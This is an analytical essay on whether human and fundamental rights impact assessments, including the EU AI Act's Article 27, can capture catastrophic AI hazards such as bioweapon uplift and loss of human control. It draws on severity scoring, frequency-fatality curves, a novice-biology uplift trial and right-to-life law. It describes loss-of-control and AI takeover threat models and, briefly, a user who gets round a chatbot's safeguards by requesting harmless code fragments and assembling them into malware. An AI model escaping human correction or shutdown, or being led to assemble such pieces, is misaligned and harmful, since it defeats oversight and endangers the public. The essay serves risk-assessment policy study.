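# Whether rights impact assessments can represent catastrophic AI risks

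## What a rights impact assessment counts, and what a catastrophic AI hazard is

A rights impact assessment is a structured study, usually done before deployment, of how an AI system could harm people's human or fundamental rights. "Fundamental rights" is the term in EU law for a list that largely overlaps with international human rights. Companies assess their products, and public bodies assess systems they plan to use on the public. The assessor identifies whom the system affects, what it does to them or helps others decide about them, and which of their rights it could harm. The method suits many uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or facial recognition.

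Governments and AI companies also worry about catastrophic harms, such as an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon, or people losing the ability to stop an AI system that is doing damage. An event like this is usually thought improbable in any one year, but it could kill an enormous number of people, and nobody can say in advance who they would be. Human rights lawyers, companies and AI safety researchers disagree about whether a rights impact assessment can represent these harms.

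### Where the method comes from

Many early human rights impact assessments concerned projects with a fixed site. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) cites, for example, a 2014 study of the Bisha mine in Eritrea. An assessor can visit a mine and talk to its workers and neighbours.

Rights impact assessments are commonly based on the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Human rights treaties generally bind states and place no direct legal duties on companies. The 31 Principles partly fill that gap by setting out a corporate responsibility to respect human rights and a process for meeting it, called due diligence. The company assesses its actual and potential impacts, acts on what it finds, tracks the results and reports on them. According to the commentary to Principle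 18, the company should begin the assessment by identifying who may be affected, then list the relevant rights and project how the activity could harm those people. The stated purpose is to understand "specific impacts on specific people, given a specific context of operations". Companies should consult those people directly or, where they cannot, turn to independent experts or human rights defenders.

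Consultants have since turned this into a working procedure. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025), from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which advises companies, divides it into seven steps. The assessor sets the scope, which might be a whole model, a single feature or a sale to one customer, and secures the cooperation of the teams involved. The assessor then does background research, followed by interviews with staff, outside experts and, where feasible, users. Next, the assessor goes through a long list of internationally recognised rights and records how the product could harm each one. Finally, the assessor ranks the harms by severity and likelihood, and recommends action based on how closely the company is connected to each harm and how much influence it has.

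Google Cloud's 2019 celebrity recognition tool, which searched images and video for famous faces, went through this process. Lindsey Andersen of BSR, which carried out the assessment, described it at a symposium recorded in the National Academies' *How to Conduct a Human Rights Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The assessors found risks to the privacy of people in the database, to free expression if governments used the tool for censorship, and to bodily security if someone used it to threaten a celebrity. Google then limited the tool to professionally filmed media, narrowed its definition of a celebrity, let celebrities opt out and began screening customers. Two of those risks came from misuse by third parties, so the method also covers uses that a product's maker doesn't intend. The assessors could deal with this misuse because they knew whose faces were in the database.

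Two offshoots apply the same idea to algorithms. Algorithmic impact assessments examine a system's likely social effects, often against a company's own AI principles or a ready-made list of harms. BSR notes that they have no agreed definition or standard method. The fundamental rights impact assessment is a legal duty under the EU's AI Act. Mantelero traces it to human rights impact assessments and data protection impact assessments. The European Parliament got it included during negotiations over the Act, which he describes as primarily product safety regulation.

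That duty does not apply yet. In 2026 the EU revised the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Some companies wanted the assessments removed, according to *AI Omnibus*, an analysis by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, but the EU kept them. The amending regulation (Council of the EU, 2026) changes the content of the rules on assessments only by addressing how an assessment may draw on an existing data protection assessment and how the official questionnaire should allow for this. The changes entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The start date for the duty moved to 2 December 2027, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also lists a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

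### The three units

Under the United Nations' 2012 Interpretive Guide to the Principles, an adverse human rights impact occurs whenever an action reduces or removes a person's ability to enjoy their human rights. A rights impact assessment counts the three things in this definition: an affected person or group, an action that affects them, and an infringement of a right.

AI assessments tend to define the middle unit, the action, more narrowly than the UN wording requires. A mining company that pollutes a river has acted, though it has made no decision about any particular villager. AI assessments developed around systems that sort and score people, so assessors usually look for a decision about someone, such as a refused loan or a flagged claim. How much this narrower definition matters depends on the hazard, and it matters a great deal for those discussed below.

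All three units appear in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision. It lists six elements, (a) to (f), and places the duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

Point (c) covers the affected group, described as "the categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected" in the specific context of use. Points (a) and (b) cover the decision or action by requiring the deployer to describe the processes in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose, and for how long and how often. The infringement is split between the opening words, which require an assessment of the impact on fundamental rights, and point (d), which deals with specific risks of harm and does not mention rights. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental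 Rights*, call point (d) the crucial provision. On one reading they consider, the assessor checks whether each scenario in which the deployer will use the system could breach a legal obligation, so the article tests the effect on rights only indirectly. Points (e) and (f) cover human oversight and what the deployer will do if a risk materialises, including how people can complain.

Point (d) concerns harm to the categories of people "identified pursuant to point (c)", so the deployer must name the people affected before it can record the harm. The form therefore has no place for a harm that can't be tied to a nameable group. Both points also contain the word "likely", which gives a deployer a textual reason to leave out remote possibilities, although a lawyer could answer that point (d) only requires harm to those people to be likely if the risk occurs.

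The article also binds only public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. It excludes high-risk systems in point 2 of the Act's Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure such as water, electricity and road traffic. If one of these systems failed, it could hurt many people at once without anyone having made a decision about those people.

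### How assessors measure severity

After listing the harms, the assessor compares them. Under Guiding Principle 14, severity depends on "scale, scope and irremediable character". Scale is how grave the harm is for those who suffer it. Scope is the number of people affected, and the Interpretive Guide includes people harmed later, for example by the delayed effects of environmental damage. The last factor, which most practitioners call remediability or reversibility, concerns whether anyone can restore the victims to a position at least equivalent to their position before the harm. Money counts only so far as it achieves that, so a refund can reverse a fine but compensation cannot reverse a death.

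Likelihood is separate from severity. BSR combines the two into a measure called salience, while the Interpretive Guide gives severity more weight. One of the positions below relies on the Guide's rule.

Practitioners often turn these factors into levels. The symposium participants Andersen taught had a table with three levels for each factor. For scope, a "small" harm reached a minority of the relevant population, a "medium" one more than half, and a "large" one a significant part or all of it. This works well when the relevant population is one bank's customers, but the assessor must decide who the relevant population is before scoring anything.

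BSR acknowledges that an assessment may not capture "higher-level societal impacts", because human rights focus mainly on individuals. The same guide also lists this focus on people, in preference to "more nebulous high-level impacts", among the method's benefits. BSR notes two other limits. Calculating the probability of a risk can be impossible, and the severity of a harm from a general-purpose chatbot will vary so much with context that BSR advises judging it only at a high level.

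### Weapons uplift and loss of control

A catastrophic AI hazard is a source of possible harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Such harm is usually judged unlikely in any one year. Policy discussion focuses mostly on two of these hazards.

Weapons uplift is the extra ability an AI model gives someone to make or use a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon. The word "extra" is important. A novice with a library card and a search engine already has some chance of success, perhaps a tiny one, and uplift is the difference the model makes to it:

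uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success without it

A model that recites textbook microbiology may provide almost none. One that finds the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure may provide a lot.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It comes in degrees. An engineer who needs an hour to shut down a misbehaving program has briefly lost control. In the catastrophic version, the loss is lasting and the system has real power over the world.

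The two hazards differ in who or what does the damage. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of general-purpose AI, puts biological and chemical risks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, according to a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). EU regulators treat them together in a code of practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Both are among the four risks that these developers must always assess, along with cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk and explicitly excludes AI systems, whereas Article 27 covers deployers of systems. So EU assessors who look for pathogen risks and those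 who look for unfair benefits decisions work under separate rules and usually in separate organisations.

Both hazards are diffuse, for reasons that tend to occur together. A popular model has millions of users, nearly all of them harmless, and its developer cannot tell beforehand which will attempt an attack. The victims are third parties who may never have used the model or heard of the company.

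The causal chain between the two is long. For a weapon to cause a catastrophe, the model has to give an answer, and a person has to act on it, obtain materials, succeed in the laboratory, and release something that then spreads. Any of these steps can fail, and the developer cannot see most of them. BSR describes a small version of this problem, in which a user asks a chatbot for individually harmless pieces of code, then assembles them into a malicious program on another platform. Loss of control has its own chain, which runs from the developer's training choices, through the permissions customers grant the system, to what the system does with them.

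A general-purpose model also has no single intended use. Ferrigno and colleagues treat risk analysis as a set of "what if" questions. The assessor lists the scenarios in which someone will deploy the system, then tests each for legal breaches and damage to rights. The list is short for a narrow system, but they argue that the high-level scenarios for general-purpose models with systemic risk include all those for high-risk systems, and that in practice nobody can list them all.

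Insurers and safety engineers prefer to estimate risk from how often something has gone wrong before, but neither hazard has yet caused a catastrophe. That could mean the risk is negligible, or that it is too new to have caused one. According to Inside Privacy's summary, the Safety Report finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI assistance raises the real-world risk from weapons, because practical barriers to making them remain.

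### One template, filled in twice

The template below illustrates the difference with two invented cases. It follows the elements of Article 27 and adds boxes for severity and likelihood. In the first case, a city with 40,000 benefit claimants uses a program to score claims for possible fraud. The program flags 800 claims a month, and past audits found that 200 of those were honest. In the second, a company releases a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) that might help a novice make a pathogen. Article 27 would not apply to that release, so the second column shows only how the template's units work when applied outside the article's scope.

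| Box | Welfare-fraud scoring | Release of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Process and intended purpose | Rank claims so that investigators know which to open | Almost any task a user brings |
| Period and frequency | Monthly, for two years | Continuous, for as long as anyone can use the model |
| Who is affected | 40,000 claimants, with closer attention to migrants and single parents | Everyone |
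| Decision or action about them | An official opens an investigation and suspends payment | *Empty* |
| Rights at risk | Social security, privacy, non-discrimination | Life, health |
| Scale | Lost income, debt, sometimes eviction | Death |
| Scope | About 200 honest claimants a month | Anywhere from nobody to everyone |
| Reversibility | Back payment repairs much of it | None for the dead |
| Likelihood | Near certain, at a known rate | *Empty* |
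| Human oversight | An official reviews each flag | Staff can block accounts, but nobody watches the laboratory |
| If the harm occurs | Appeal, back payment, correction of the score | *Empty* |

Part of the second column can be filled in immediately. The rights box has a clear answer, and scale and reversibility get the gravest answers available. Those three boxes are evidence that human rights are relevant to pandemics.

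"Everyone" is a correct answer to the question of who is affected, but it does not help the assessor carry out the assessment. The city's assessor can interview claimants, compare error rates between migrants and others, and send each person a notice, while the model company's assessor cannot do any of this with the population of the world. The company's assessor could name narrower groups, such as people with weak immune systems or people in countries with few hospitals. But these groups would be especially vulnerable in almost any pandemic, so naming them would not help the company decide what to change about its model.

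An assessor could put several things in the empty box for a decision, but none fits well. The company decided to release the model, but that was not a decision about any victim. The model answered a question from the attacker, not from a victim. The attack does fall on the victims, but it is carried out by someone the company has never met. An assessor who went back to the broader UN wording would have an easier time, because the Guiding Principles cover harms directly linked to a company's products through its business relationships, even where the company did not contribute to them. It is a separate question whether a company's link to an anonymous user counts as a business relationship.

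The company leaves the likelihood box empty because it lacks the data. The city can estimate how many people it will wrongly flag by multiplying its number of flags by its error rate. The company would need to know how many people will try to make a pathogen, how much the model improves their chances, and how far an outbreak would spread. It can run tests that help estimate the second of these. The remedy box is empty because a complaints procedure requires a surviving victim and a way to trace the harm back to the model. Relatives might sue, but they would first have to learn that an AI model was involved.

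Loss of control is even harder to record on the same form. It involves no attacker to enter in the action box. Assessors normally use the oversight box to record human oversight as a safeguard against a harm, but here the failure of that oversight is the harm.

The gaps come from the hazard, not the model. An assessor could complete nearly every box for the same frontier model if the hazard were leaking a user's personal data or producing slurs about an ethnic group.

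There are five positions on what to do about this. Some critics hold that the units these assessments count do not fit catastrophic hazards, so the assessments will overlook or misdescribe them. Others hold that human rights already cover catastrophe, through the right to life and the rule that the most severe harms take priority. Supporters of a wider method, such as the Council of Europe's HUDERIA, would have assessors count effects on democracy, the rule of law and society as a whole, as well as on rights. Another group thinks assessments should not be designed around catastrophe, because identifiable people are already being harmed. Others would run two separate assessments, one for rights and one for catastrophic risk with its own legal definitions.

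## The view that the units do not fit

Supporters of this view object to what the assessor counts before any harm occurs, though they accept that a man-made pandemic would be a human rights disaster. They think that even if an assessor had unlimited time and filled in every box about people, decisions and rights, a dangerous model would look the same on paper as a harmless one. Much of the argument for this view comes from safety engineers and philosophers writing about other subjects, such as chemical plants and charitable giving.

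### People, decisions and infringements

Assessors find faults in a system largely by comparing how it treats different groups of people. If a fraud-scoring program wrongly flags migrants twice as often as other claimants, the city can look for the fault in how the program scores migrants. But suppose a company has built two models, and only one can coach a novice through difficult laboratory work. The people a pandemic could kill and the rights they would lose are the same for both models. The models differ in what they can do, and the template has no box for that, so more careful research into the affected population would not reveal the difference.

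A defender could reply that an assessor doesn't need to know who the victims are. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a "hypothetical person" who stands in some fixed relation to a hazard, such as the person most exposed to it. For people living outside a nuclear site, analysts construct three hypothetical people whose habits would give them the highest realistic doses of radiation. An AI assessor could do the same, which would solve the problem of anonymity. But this method measures the risk to one imaginary person, and the example of eight billion people below shows a flaw in that measure.

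The decision unit has a different problem. Notice, explanation and appeal all assume that someone has made a judgement about a particular person, but nobody makes a judgement about the neighbours of a chemical plant when a tank ruptures. A company's decision to release a model does matter, but as a cause of harm. Assessing it means comparing the chance of an attack if the company releases the model with the chance if it doesn't, and that comparison includes no individual victim. An AI system that has escaped control might make many decisions about identifiable people, but it is a catastrophic hazard because nobody can stop the next decision, which is a fact about the system and its operators.

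The fraud program infringes rights from its first month, so the city can count the infringements and adjust the program. A model that could help start a pandemic doesn't infringe anyone's right to life until someone dies, unless exposing people to a risk is itself an infringement, which philosophers dispute. The count stays at zero for years and might then jump to millions, too late for the assessment to help.

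Legal scholars were uneasy about combining the concepts of risk and rights well before general-purpose AI models arrived. *A risk to a right?*, an article written while the EU was preparing its data protection regulation, warned that merging the two could change their meanings into "something hardly predictable". *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) examines the difficulties that fundamental rights create for risk regulation.

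The AI Act's wording gives the critics some support. Its definition of systemic risk lists harm to fundamental rights alongside harm to health, safety, security and society at large. If an assessor could restate every harm to health or security as an infringement of a right, most of that list would be redundant. Lawyers might answer that legislators often list overlapping things to be safe. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) adopted the Act's definition, reviewed 86 papers and arrived at 13 categories. Fundamental rights is one category, loss of control falls under another, and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons fall under a third.

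Uuk and colleagues also repeat an example of harm without any infringement of rights: many subtle manipulations of political messages together change the result of an election. The example helps the critics less than it may seem to, because it does not extend to mass death. Someone who dies in a pandemic has plainly lost something that the right to life protects, so in that case the critics have to rely on when the infringement happens and what the assessor can learn before it.

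### Individual and societal risk

Safety engineers have a related problem with chemical plants and railways, and they deal with it by measuring two things. Individual risk is the chance that a given person is harmed in a given period. Societal risk is the chance that a single event harms many people at once, or, in the plainer words quoted in HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, "large numbers of people being killed in one go". (COMAH stands for the Control of Major Accident Hazards, the British rules for sites that hold dangerous substances.)

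As a guideline, HSE suggests a maximum tolerable annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers, outside fairly exceptional groups, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. HSE regards an annual risk of 1 in 1 million as very low and uses it as the boundary of the "broadly acceptable" region.

For societal risk, engineers draw a frequency-fatality curve, or FN-curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows how often the analyst expects an event that kills N people or more. Take an invented plant with three possible accidents:

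| Accident | Chance per year | Deaths | Chance per year of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1 in 100 | 2 | about 1 in 93 |
| Gas leak | 1 in 2,000 | 20 | about 1 in 1,333 |
| Explosion | 1 in 4,000 | 60 | 1 in 4,000 |

For each number of deaths, the analyst adds up the chances of every accident at least that deadly, puts the total in the last column, and plots it against the number of deaths.

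HSE proposes one fixed point for such a curve. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The invented plant fails this test because its explosion has a chance of 1 in 4,000 a year. Yet the three accidents together cause only 0.045 expected deaths a year. Spread evenly over 45,000 neighbours, that is an individual risk of one in a million a year. An inspector who looked only at individual risk would place the plant at the edge of the broadly acceptable region, even though it is intolerable under HSE's societal criterion.

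HSE based the figure of 1 in 5,000 on the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers judged to be just tolerable after improvements and a discussion in Parliament. HSE says the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, so it gives no ready-made limit for AI. HSE also has a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely societal risks, set out in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which explains how to judge whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable". It expects site operators to make the cheaper improvements voluntarily. The industrial precedent is therefore good evidence that societal risk needs its own measurement, but weaker evidence that regulators will act on the result.

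### Eight billion people at one in a million

An extreme example separates the two kinds of risk completely. Suppose each of the world's 8 billion people faces a one-in-a-million chance of death this year from some hazard. The expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000

If the risks are independent, as they roughly are with lightning, about 8,000 people die each year, and in most years the total falls between 7,900 and 8,100. If the risks are fully correlated, there is a one in a million chance each year that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does.

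Each person's risk is the same in both cases, and so is the expected number of deaths. An assessor who works out the risk to each person will therefore record the same result for both, and multiplying by the number of people won't distinguish them. The cases differ in whether people die together, which isn't a fact about any one person.

In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) prove that, for two people whose individual risks of death are fixed, raising the correlation between those risks always makes the distribution of deaths "more catastrophic", by which they mean that it has the same average but a wider spread. In one of their examples, the first person has a one in two chance of dying and the second has a one in four chance. If their deaths coincide as often as possible, there is a one in four chance that both die.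 If their deaths never coincide, there is a three in four chance that exactly one dies. The expected number of deaths is 0.75 either way.

The correlated case would even do well on a check for discrimination, since it exposes everyone equally. Ralph Keeney found a similar conflict in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). According to Bernard and colleagues, he showed that when people's risks are independent, sharing the total risk more equally always makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic. An assessor who evens out the burden between groups, as rights practice encourages, may therefore make a large loss of life more likely.

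HSE's fixed point does not distinguish the two cases either. Independent deaths don't happen in one event, so they never reach 50 at a time, and the end of the species at one in a million a year is much rarer than 1 in 5,000. An analyst therefore needs the whole curve. The simplest way to extend HSE's point is to reduce the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths, which gives a limit of 1 in 800 billion a year for 8 billion deaths. The frequency in the correlated case is 800,000 times that limit. This limit isn't a serious standard, because it applies a judgement about one stretch of the Thames to the whole planet, but it does show that a frequency-fatality curve can record whether deaths happen together, which the per-person figure leaves out.

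Whether the difference should matter is open to dispute. Bernard and colleagues note that it is not obvious that society should be averse to catastrophes as such, and someone who cares only about expected deaths can regard the two cases as equally bad. But when a hazard kills 8,000 people every year, investigators can study the deaths to identify causes and trends, and can find out whether a precaution works. The correlated hazard produces no such evidence until it is too late to use it, so it calls for a different kind of assessment even if the two are morally equal.

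Philosophers who weigh moral claims one person at a time have reached uncomfortable results in similar cases. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can pay either for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or for AI security research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe killing all 100 million people in a country. The research saves 50 lives in expectation. Curran argues that anyone sceptical about adding up different people's claims should still choose the patients, because each of the 100 million has only a tiny complaint. If the risks to the 100 million were independent, Arthur could tell the patients that he expected to save 50 other people. Because the risks are correlated, he will almost certainly save nobody, so the 100 million have a weaker case than they would if the risks were independent.

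Curran uses this argument against longtermism, the view that improving the far future deserves very high priority, and she accepts the argument's conclusion. A critic of rights assessments can use the same argument to show how little weight a catastrophe gets when the assessor considers one person at a time.

However, this conclusion does not follow from every person-centred view. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) compares a one-in-ten-thousand chance that 8 million New Yorkers die with the certain death of 100 Texans. The standard theories imply that we should save the Texans. Francis argues that we should protect the New Yorkers, because even a small risk of death should remain relevant when weighed against a certain death. If he is right, concern for individuals is compatible with taking catastrophe seriously. The assessor would still need to know how likely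 the event is and how many people it would kill, which interviews with affected people won't establish.

### A scenario, a capability and a change in probability

Researchers who assess frontier models by hazard start from a threat scenario, a chain of steps by which a person or an AI system could cause a disaster. They look for capabilities that would make one of those steps easier, and then estimate how much the model changes the probability of the whole chain. They consider the victims last, as a number of deaths.

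Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue for this approach by citing aviation and nuclear power. Building on earlier work by Campos and colleagues, they want developers to look for unknown risks as well as familiar ones and to model how each could cause harm. A developer should then state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, and set measurable warning levels that trigger stronger safeguards. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that states no limit still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders can't easily challenge a limit set this way. All 12 companies they examined scored below 25% on defining such a limit.

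According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), analyses based only on what a model can do often miss how attackers behave, whom they target and the exact path to harm. A capability that seems tolerable by itself may also become worrying when combined with another.

The largest public experiment on uplift in laboratory biology is described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus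 from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The researchers told participants the goals but gave them no protocols, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), so the measured uplift was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. There were some signs that models helped with individual tasks and steps. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

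Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, the multiplier was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Both intervals extend below 1, so the results don't rule out that access to AI reduced the chance of success.

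A null result from this trial is weak evidence of safety. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. They also warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, since novices are getting better at using AI and the models keep improving. All the models in the trial are now out of date. On the other hand, a real attacker would have to obtain the materials and equipment, which the laboratory supplied, and join the tasks into one project, which participants did not have to do.

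None of the people whom Hong and colleagues studied was a stand-in for a victim. They stood in for the attacker, about whom a rights assessment asks very little. To see where such a result would go in a hazard-based assessment, consider a simple formula:

extra outbreaks per year = attempts per year × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × chance that a success causes an outbreak

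Suppose, using invented numbers, that 25 novices try each year, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding without AI, and one success in ten causes an outbreak that kills a million people. With the trial's multiplier of 1.32 for the core tasks, the model adds one outbreak every 12,500 years, or 80 expected deaths a year. At the top of the trial's interval, it adds one about every 3,000 years, or roughly 340 expected deaths a year. At the bottom, it prevents 78 expected deaths a year, presumably by misleading would-be attackers. The estimate is crude because the trial covered only part of what an attacker has to do, but it now depends on the model's abilities, as it should.

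### Are the probabilities guesswork?

One objection is that only one of those inputs came from a measurement, and even that one ranges from harm to benefit. Multiplying it by three guesses produces another guess that looks misleadingly precise. Some researchers who favour estimating these risks concede much of this. *Dark Speculation* (2025) starts from the admission that many frontier risks are "not only unobserved but unanticipated by analysts", so nobody can yet list the events the probabilities should apply to.

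The laboratory trial gives some support to the objection. When Hong and colleagues planned it, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. In a companion study, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both sets of figures implied that AI would more than double the success rate, and the 27% predicted for the model group was about five times the actual rate. An assessment that relied on these experts would have considerably overstated the uplift, at least for the models available that summer.

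Yet people know about this error only because the forecasters had put a number on something an experiment could check. If an assessor rates catastrophe as a whole "unlikely", no feasible experiment will contradict the rating. Breaking a scenario into steps at least shows which guess matters most and which one data could replace. Rights assessors also need likelihoods and, as BSR concedes, cannot always calculate them, so they can't claim an advantage here.

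Work on cyberattacks, where there are more incidents to learn from, has gone further. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied the six-step method to nine risk models. The estimates came from a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views, and from language models simulating experts. The results are tentative. The paper is meant to help prompt a shift from qualitative to quantitative assessment like the one in nuclear power and aviation.

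Nuclear regulators heard the same complaint. In its account of the risks from nuclear power, HSE recalled that many experts thought quantification "too uncertain and too difficult a matter for people generally to grasp", but it published its figures anyway. The comparison makes AI risks look somewhat easier to quantify than they are. Reactor engineers could test pumps and valves thousands of times, and those parts don't adapt to a new safeguard as an AI system might.

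For cases with so little data, *Dark Speculation* proposes that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios, insurance underwriters assign probabilities and losses to them, and decision-makers combine the results. This might improve the list of scenarios, but *Dark Speculation* acknowledges that the method cannot eliminate the deeper uncertainty.

Scenarios can also miss harms that don't arrive as a single event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden AI takeover with a slow accumulation of smaller harms, such as misinformation and economic instability, that weaken society until some shock makes it collapse. An assessor who models one attack at a time could overlook this slow accumulation, while a good rights assessment might catch some of its early stages. The case against the old units is therefore stronger for hazards with a recognisable chain of events,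 such as an engineered pandemic, than for slow decline.

When estimates of probability remain poor, HSE tests how far a conclusion depends on its assumptions, and it does not treat an absence of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk. It may also give more weight to how severe the consequences would be than to how likely they are. This brings hazard-based assessment close to human rights practice, which puts the most severe harms first.

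## The view that human rights already cover catastrophe

Supporters of this view think catastrophe belongs at the top of a rights assessment. A pandemic that kills a million people takes a million lives that the right to life protects. Assessors don't need to know beforehand who the victims will be, because every human being holds that right. Assessors who overlook such a harm have applied the method badly, and they can correct this without adding a new unit.

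Lawyers developed much of this reasoning to oppose nuclear weapons. *Human Rights Versus Nuclear Weapons* (2021), from the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, describes renewed interest in applying human rights law to "one of the principal threats to the human future". *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity?* (2023), an essay from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, applies the same reasoning to AI. It notes that some scientists rank uncontrolled advances in AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics, and calls the neglect of human rights standards in AI policy "a real oversight".

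*Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks* points out that people create these risks through science and technology, so they are fully responsible for any resulting damage. An asteroid could kill millions without infringing anyone's rights, but a company trains and releases an AI model, and a government allows the release.

### The right to life and weapons of mass destruction

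The main legal support for this view is the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018. The Committee's independent experts monitor compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the 1966 treaty whose Article 6 protects the right to life. The Committee interprets the treaty in its general comments, which do not bind states as the treaty does, but courts and lawyers often rely on them.

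The Committee calls the right to life "the supreme right", which states may not suspend even in an emergency that threatens the nation. Deprivation of life includes foreseeable and preventable killing as well as intentional killing, and can result from a failure to act. States' obligations extend to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and a state may violate Article 6 even if nobody dies.

This last point addresses the critics' complaint that no infringement can be counted until the catastrophe happens. A government that ignored a foreseeable threat could be in breach before any catastrophe occurred. However, the case the Committee cites for this point is *Chongwe v. Zambia*, in which police shot and wounded an opposition politician. The person in danger was identifiable, and courts have been more hesitant about risks to people who cannot be identified.

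In 1984, the UN Human Rights Committee's *CCPR General Comment No. 14* listed nuclear weapons among the greatest threats to the right to life, partly because they might go off without a war. The 2018 comment replaced that text and declares the threat or use of any weapon of mass destruction incompatible with respect for the right to life. States "must take all necessary measures" to stop these weapons from spreading, including to non-state actors, and must protect people against accidental use.

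The paragraph singles out nuclear weapons and never mentions biological ones. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's record of the meeting, one member, Ms Pazartzis, said that the paragraph's first sentence, as then drafted, clearly covered other weapons of mass destruction. The chair reminded members that the comment was about the right to life and that the drafters could not deal with every related subject.

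This paragraph could easily cover weapons uplift. If a government lets a company release a model that can help a novice make a pathogen, it has arguably failed to keep such weapons from non-state actors. The UN Human Rights Committee hasn't applied the paragraph this way. The only AI systems it discusses in the comment are autonomous weapons, which it says states should not develop and put into operation unless someone has established that their use conforms with Article 6. A similar rule for frontier models would require the developer to show that a release was safe, but the Committee wrote this one for weapons.

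### Duties to protect people from others

A state has a negative duty not to kill people arbitrarily and positive duties to act, including by protecting people from one another. The UN Human Rights Committee bases the positive duties on the Covenant's general requirement that states ensure rights and on the statement in Article 6 that law must protect the right to life.

The positive duty arises when a threat to life is reasonably foreseeable, even if it comes from a private person or a company. The state must then take reasonable measures that do not burden it disproportionately. The Committee's examples include supervising private hospitals and transport companies and keeping potentially lethal weapons from unauthorised people. States must also plan for disasters such as radioactive accidents and "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services". The duty can extend abroad,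 because a state must regulate companies under its jurisdiction whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the lives of people elsewhere.

Applied to AI, the duty would lead a government to require by law that developers look for dangerous capabilities before release. Developers could hardly call weapons uplift unforeseeable, since they already test for it and the EU's code of practice requires some of them to assess it. They could argue more plausibly that their impact is not "direct", because many steps separate a model's answer from an outbreak.

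The choice between the Committee's two standards also matters. Under the general duty, a government may consider how much a safeguard would burden it. The paragraph on weapons of mass destruction has no such allowance, although it ties the required measures to states' existing international obligations. A government that regarded a frontier model as an ordinary product would therefore have more room to refuse a burdensome safeguard than one that regarded it as a route to a biological weapon.

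Some international lawyers argue that the right to life, together with the precautionary principle, already obliges states to regulate AI's existential risks. Under that principle, a government should not wait for full scientific certainty before acting against harm that may be irreversible. The Committee refers to precaution only when discussing the environment, so this argument goes further than the comment does.

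### Severity before likelihood

The United Nations Guiding Principles favour attention to catastrophe when companies set priorities. Under Principle 24, a company that cannot address all its harms at once should start with those that are most severe or that delay would make impossible to remedy. The UN's interpretive guide, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), acknowledges that ordinary risk management treats probability as a primary factor alongside severity, but says that for human rights a low probability "alone cannot justify" giving a severe harm less priority.

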